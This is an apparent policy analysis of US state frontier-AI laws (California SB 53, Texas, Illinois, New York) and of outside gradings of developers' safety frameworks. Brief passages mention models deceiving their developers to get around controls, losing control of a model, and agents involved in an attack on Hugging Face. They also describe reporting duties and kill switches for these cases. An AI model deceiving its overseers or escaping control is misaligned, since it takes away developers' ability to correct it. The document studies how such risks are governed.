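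The law has a stronger effect after publication, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. Suppose a company writes that it will test its safeguards every three months, following NIST's suggested action MS-2.6-007. Skipping a test would then break California law, even though NIST's suggestion is voluntary. A competitor that promised only to "take account of" NIST guidance could skip the tests with much less risk.

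SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is rarely false. The fine is also small, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the duty to report, unless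 the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way or caused enormous losses.

Federal guidance could become binding through another provision of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then follow the federal document instead, but would violate SB 53 by failing to meet it. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA would probably not qualify because they set no deadline for reports to government, though NIST could fix that by adding one.

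SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers on easier terms than NIST suggests in AI 600-1. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, not a well-substantiated case. But the protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only disclosures to authorities or to certain people inside the company. It may not protect someone who speaks to an outside evaluator.

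### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act mentions NIST's Generative AI Profile by name. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, deployer or someone else;
- through testing, including red-teaming;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
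- through an internal review process, if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

The profile matters only for the fourth. A company that finds its violation by red-teaming has a defence even if it has not followed the profile (AI 600-1). Complying with the profile apparently provides no defence if the company learns of the violation from the attorney general's letter.

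Many companies won't need the defence. The attorney general has to give 60 days' notice before suing and can't sue a company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and makes any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 for each violation, or up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

The wording also ties Texas law to a document the state doesn't control. If NIST revised the profile, the defence would change without a vote by the Texas legislature.

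This defence matters only when a developer is accused of something the act prohibits, and the act contains no duty to prevent catastrophes. It bars companies from developing or deploying AI with the intention of inciting self-harm, violence or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. Other provisions cover constitutional rights, biometric data, sexual deepfakes and sexual content involving children, and some apply only to government. A developer whose model unintentionally helped someone make a biological weapon would probably not have violated the act, and so would not need the defence.

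The defence also applies only when the attorney general sues under the act. It does not protect companies from ordinary negligence suits, where victims of a catastrophe would be more likely to bring their claims.

The profile's gaps on loss of control and on deciding whether to proceed weaken the incentive further. The act also does not explain what it means to "substantially" comply with 212 voluntary suggestions.

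Suppose one developer carefully tests whether its models help with weapons and keeps its agents tightly contained, while another does little of either but follows most of NIST's actions on bias and content provenance. Internal reviews at both find that a product team deliberately built a tool that discriminates against a protected group. The second developer has a good claim to the defence, but the first might lose it if a court decided that its safety programme did not match the profile or another recognised framework.

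Under the Texas approach, a cautious company aiming for substantial compliance may adopt the whole profile, including its weapons tests. But the attorney general would have to raise missing biology tests in a lawsuit about discrimination, and a judge might well find the omission irrelevant.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a more demanding defence. Even a company that found a violation through testing had to cure it and follow the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it did no more to address catastrophic risk. Colorado postponed the act to 30 June 2026. Companies should not rely on its defence, because the state appears to have replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027.

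### Illinois's required audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

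Each year a large developer will have to hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with the act's framework requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must report any material deviations and assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

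One version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where it covers how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the results. It doesn't specify how many red-teamers are enough or what chance of a biological attack is too high.

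The auditor has to take its criteria from the act's list of topics and the developer's own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". The AI RMF becomes a criterion only if the developer has written it into its framework or the auditor uses it to interpret a vague passage.

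Even then, the NIST framework would be a weak criterion on the most important points. An auditor could confirm under Map 1.5 that a developer had documented its risk tolerance, however high that tolerance was. The EU's Code of Practice is easier to audit because it is more specific, for example in setting 20 business days for most outside evaluations. A developer that has signed the Code could write those details into its state framework. Illinois auditors could then check them, and California could fine the developer for ignoring them.

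### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Both concern audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 requires these auditors to register with the state and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered people from offering or conducting such audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that registrants must submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or have any interest, including a business interest, that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.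 That rule could prevent a consultancy from auditing a developer with which it runs a joint business, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the state to consider existing standards and frameworks when it writes the criteria for designation. These criteria are for choosing auditors and don't specify what an AI developer must do to pass.

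Earlier versions of the bill came closer to settling that. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certifiers would once have had to submit plans for mitigating CBRN, cyber and other high-impact risks. A developer with a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if sued over an injury. A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI.

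Lawmakers removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, which the software industry group BSA welcomed. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The abandoned presumption would have rewarded work on catastrophic risk more directly than the Texas defence does, because it covered injury claims and the certifier had to address weapons and loss of control of models.

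Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA still thought state rules for verification organisations were premature, arguing that national and international standards were still being developed and that a California regime could add to fragmentation. The concern about timing is fair, since a state that fixed detailed tests in 2026 might soon have to replace them. But Illinois developers need auditors by 2028 whether or not the standards are ready, and rules on competence and independence will go out of date much more slowly than tests.

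On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to publish its designation criteria by 1 May 2027 and to open the registry earlier than planned. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as dates for the registry. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers, a government-verified "kill switch", and extending incident reports to more loss-of-control events. Extending the reports would address the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

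### Overlapping state laws and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois borrowed from both.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
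| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these three laws have effectively become a national standard. That seems right for the largest companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, and running one incident process with a 72-hour deadline is easier than running three. Fragmentation is a stronger objection to conflicting audit rules than to these disclosure duties.

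Congress could pass a federal law that displaces (pre-empts) these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't displace state laws either.

The states have prepared for possible federal pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In a signing statement included in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the Texas governor told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law eventually barred enforcement.

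In September 2026, Newsom and OpenAI were still calling for national rules. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported California's audit laws and wanted federal requirements that were "mandatory" and "capability-based". If Congress instead displaced the state laws without replacing them, a developer could keep citing the AI RMF in its framework, but no state could fine it for breaking the promises it made there.

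### Complaints and lawsuits

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and disputed the group's reading of the framework. An unclear sentence in the framework made the alleged violation harder to prove.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a more serious challenge but is still undecided. As of early December, no penalty against a frontier developer under SB 53 appears to have become public. Until a court decides how specific a published promise must be before a company can break it, developers have little legal reason to make theirs more specific.

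## Evidence on whether developers follow the guidance

By early December 2026, no regulator or court had established whether frontier developers keep their published safety promises. Outside researchers have tried to judge this, mostly from public documents. The Berkeley group applied its profile to released models, the nonprofit SaferAI graded companies' frontier safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute graded the companies' wider conduct.

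### Berkeley's retrospective tests

In 2023 the Berkeley group tested version 1.0 of its profile on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For each model, the researchers rated the developer's fulfillment of each step of the guidance as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information. They cautioned in Tech Policy Press that they had used only public information and had applied the guidance after release, whereas a developer would apply it while building the model.

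The ratings were partly a test of the guidance by its own writers, who wanted to find out how well it could work in practice. An "unclear" rating might mean that the developer had skipped a step or had done it privately. Some steps are much easier to see from outside than others. A system card usually shows whether a company used red teams (Measure 1.1), but seldom what executives considered before they approved the next stage of work (Manage 1.1).

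All four models came out before the profile, so even a high rating could not show that a company had followed it. High ratings were also more likely on the steps that came from industry practice.

The 2023 ratings are out of date as a guide to current conduct. The companies have replaced all four models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their frontier safety frameworks when the test came out. Barrett and colleagues published a second test, on newer models, alongside version 1.1 in January 2025. That test is also out of date, because it predates the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the agents involved in the 2026 incidents.

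### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. The graders used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0%, for a framework that didn't mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary one. A score of 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps.

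The graders scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider". They also published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify which judgments it disputes.

For risk tolerance, they looked for the maximum risk a company would accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from hacking or a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A description in words could also earn credit. This standard is stricter than NIST's wording of Map 1.5.

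| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation (includes risk tolerance) | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
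| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so readers could not tell how it had decided which dangers mattered most. Nearly all scored zero on finding new kinds of risk.

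The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a chief risk officer or involve its internal auditors now, while measuring the risk from a new model may require scientific advances. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. The median governance score was 20%.

Few of the twelve developers had set out roles for overseeing risk in writing. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final say on pausing development, or whether anyone could veto a decision to continue.

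Anthropic's scores are out of date because they are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause, which would probably lower the company's score, but its regular Risk Reports might raise it. OpenAI's scores should still be roughly right for the text of its framework, though not for the monitoring it added in 2026.

The study also includes a rare case in which outsiders could check whether a developer kept a commitment. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model. Outsiders would probably not notice a skipped internal test the way they can notice a missing model card.

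SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that ranked third. Readers can check SaferAI's published reasoning for favouritism. But G42 had worked with its graders and so probably knew what they look for, which may partly explain its rank.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers written policies as well as areas such as companies' testing, safety research and record of harm. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute's home page still listed this summer edition as the most recent in early December.

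| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

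The index does not grade risk tolerance separately. The closest grade is the one for safety frameworks, and the experts' recommendations explain some of those marks. The experts recommended that Anthropic replace its descriptive thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

They also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. SaferAI had found largely the same weaknesses seven months earlier.

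The experts thought that companies had gone backwards on pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. Anthropic still earned the best grade for its framework, but this reflects the weakness of the other frameworks more than the strength of its promise.

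Most of the overall scores have changed little in a year. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and a year later it scored 2.66. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute has added indicators since July 2025, including one on military use. These may explain small changes, but xAI's fall is probably too large to explain that way.

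The index and SaferAI also measure different aspects of governance. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, while SaferAI concentrated on risk officers, audits and boards. Anthropic's B from the index and its 49% from SaferAI therefore don't confirm each other.

The whistleblowing indicators do give the index some evidence of what companies do in practice. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They graded OpenAI before it dismissed the three employees in autumn 2026, and all the grades predate the embedded evaluators and the attack on Hugging Face.

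### Companies' replies and silence

Mistral, which ranked last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, as do the three Chinese companies in the index.

Releasing open models doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework. Mistral had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments, and SaferAI listed it among six companies that had broken that promise. Mistral is right that openness limits some safeguards, since it can't recall or monitor models after users download them.

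Mistral may still have an unpublished framework. As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to give the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk. If it has, officials there know more about Mistral's risk management than the experts who gave the company an F.

The institute sent all nine companies a survey to fill such gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral many times. A company that ignores the survey has little reason to complain that the graders overlooked its private work, but its silence doesn't prove that it has done none.

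### Claims to use the NIST framework

None of these assessments shows whether a developer uses the AI RMF or AI 600-1. Berkeley's test came closest, because its guidance follows NIST's subcategories, but the group did not check whether the companies had used the framework. SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The index tracks the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the G7's reporting process, but has no indicator for the AI RMF.

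A developer's own statement would be more direct evidence, though its value depends on the details. "We align with the NIST AI RMF" could mean that staff worked through every subcategory for every model, or only that someone once compared the headings. NIST has no register of users because nobody has to report using the framework.

A statement that outsiders could check would name the framework version, the subcategories applied, the models covered and the person who approved the work. For example, a developer might write that its risk committee reviewed a particular model's test results under Manage 1.1 before release, and that an outside auditor saw the minutes. The auditor could then confirm or deny this.

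California's disclosure law, SB 53, gives large developers a reason to make such statements. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. A promise about NIST that appeared only in the compliance framework would therefore not have affected Anthropic's score.

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could directly test the companies' claims about following the NIST AI RMF with little extra work, by choosing a few subcategories at random and asking for the records. Illinois auditors will be able to do something similar from 2028 if a developer has included the AI RMF in its published framework.

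### How much the grades reveal

SaferAI acknowledges that it may underrate companies that do good work but publish little, and overrate those that make detailed promises and break them. SB 53 could make this problem worse. If a company removed specific promises to avoid fines while its engineers carried on as before, its score would fall even though it had become no less safe.

The graders also checked mainly whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn a high mark for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high for any dangerous model to cross. It could earn credit for outside audits even if the auditor it hired knew little about AI.

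The choice of criteria also affects the rankings. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. If it had given the treatment of risks twice the weight of every other area, Google DeepMind would have led, about 22% to 21%. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it considered more than the developers' frameworks.

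*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes another method, with seven criteria and grades from A to F. Because graders use different methods, small differences in rank mean little. A finding that holds across several methods, such as the lack of measurable risk tolerances, deserves more confidence, though the graders often read the same documents.

Some of the index's indicators are questionable as measures of safety. A company gains credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though a developer could manage its risks well and still reject that statement. The experts also choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or whether it is an average of As and Fs.

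SaferAI scored developers against a deliberately aspirational standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that its models are 34% safe or that it has done a third of the necessary work.

### A study of whether the guidance works

Knowing exactly which companies followed the guidance would not show that it had reduced harm. None of these assessments compares harm with and without the guidance, and a careful company might have avoided the same accidents without it.

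Counting incidents would not settle the question either, because companies that monitor their agents well will find more incidents. Comparing the same company before and after it adopted the guidance is also difficult because its models would have become more capable in the meantime.

A better study would plant faults, so that the researchers knew how many there were to find. Outside evaluators could secretly connect a test machine to a dummy server that appeared to be on the internet, or give a model a harmless hidden ability. They would record whether the developer's staff found the fault before the run or release.

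The evaluators would randomly assign development teams to follow either the nine Berkeley steps or the company's usual procedure. They would also check that the first group carried out the steps, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that staff had ignored the guidance.

Suppose teams normally find half of the faults, and the guidance raises this to 70%. The study would need about 190 trials, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Eight developers could run about 24 trials each. They would need more trials if the same teams took part repeatedly, because a team that finds one fault is more likely to find the next.

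Staff might also tell colleagues in the other group what they had learned, which would make the guidance look less useful than it was. The companies could reduce this sharing by introducing the guidance to one department at a time, in random order. They would have to agree beforehand to publish the results, since a developer whose staff missed most of the faults would have a strong reason to keep the results private.
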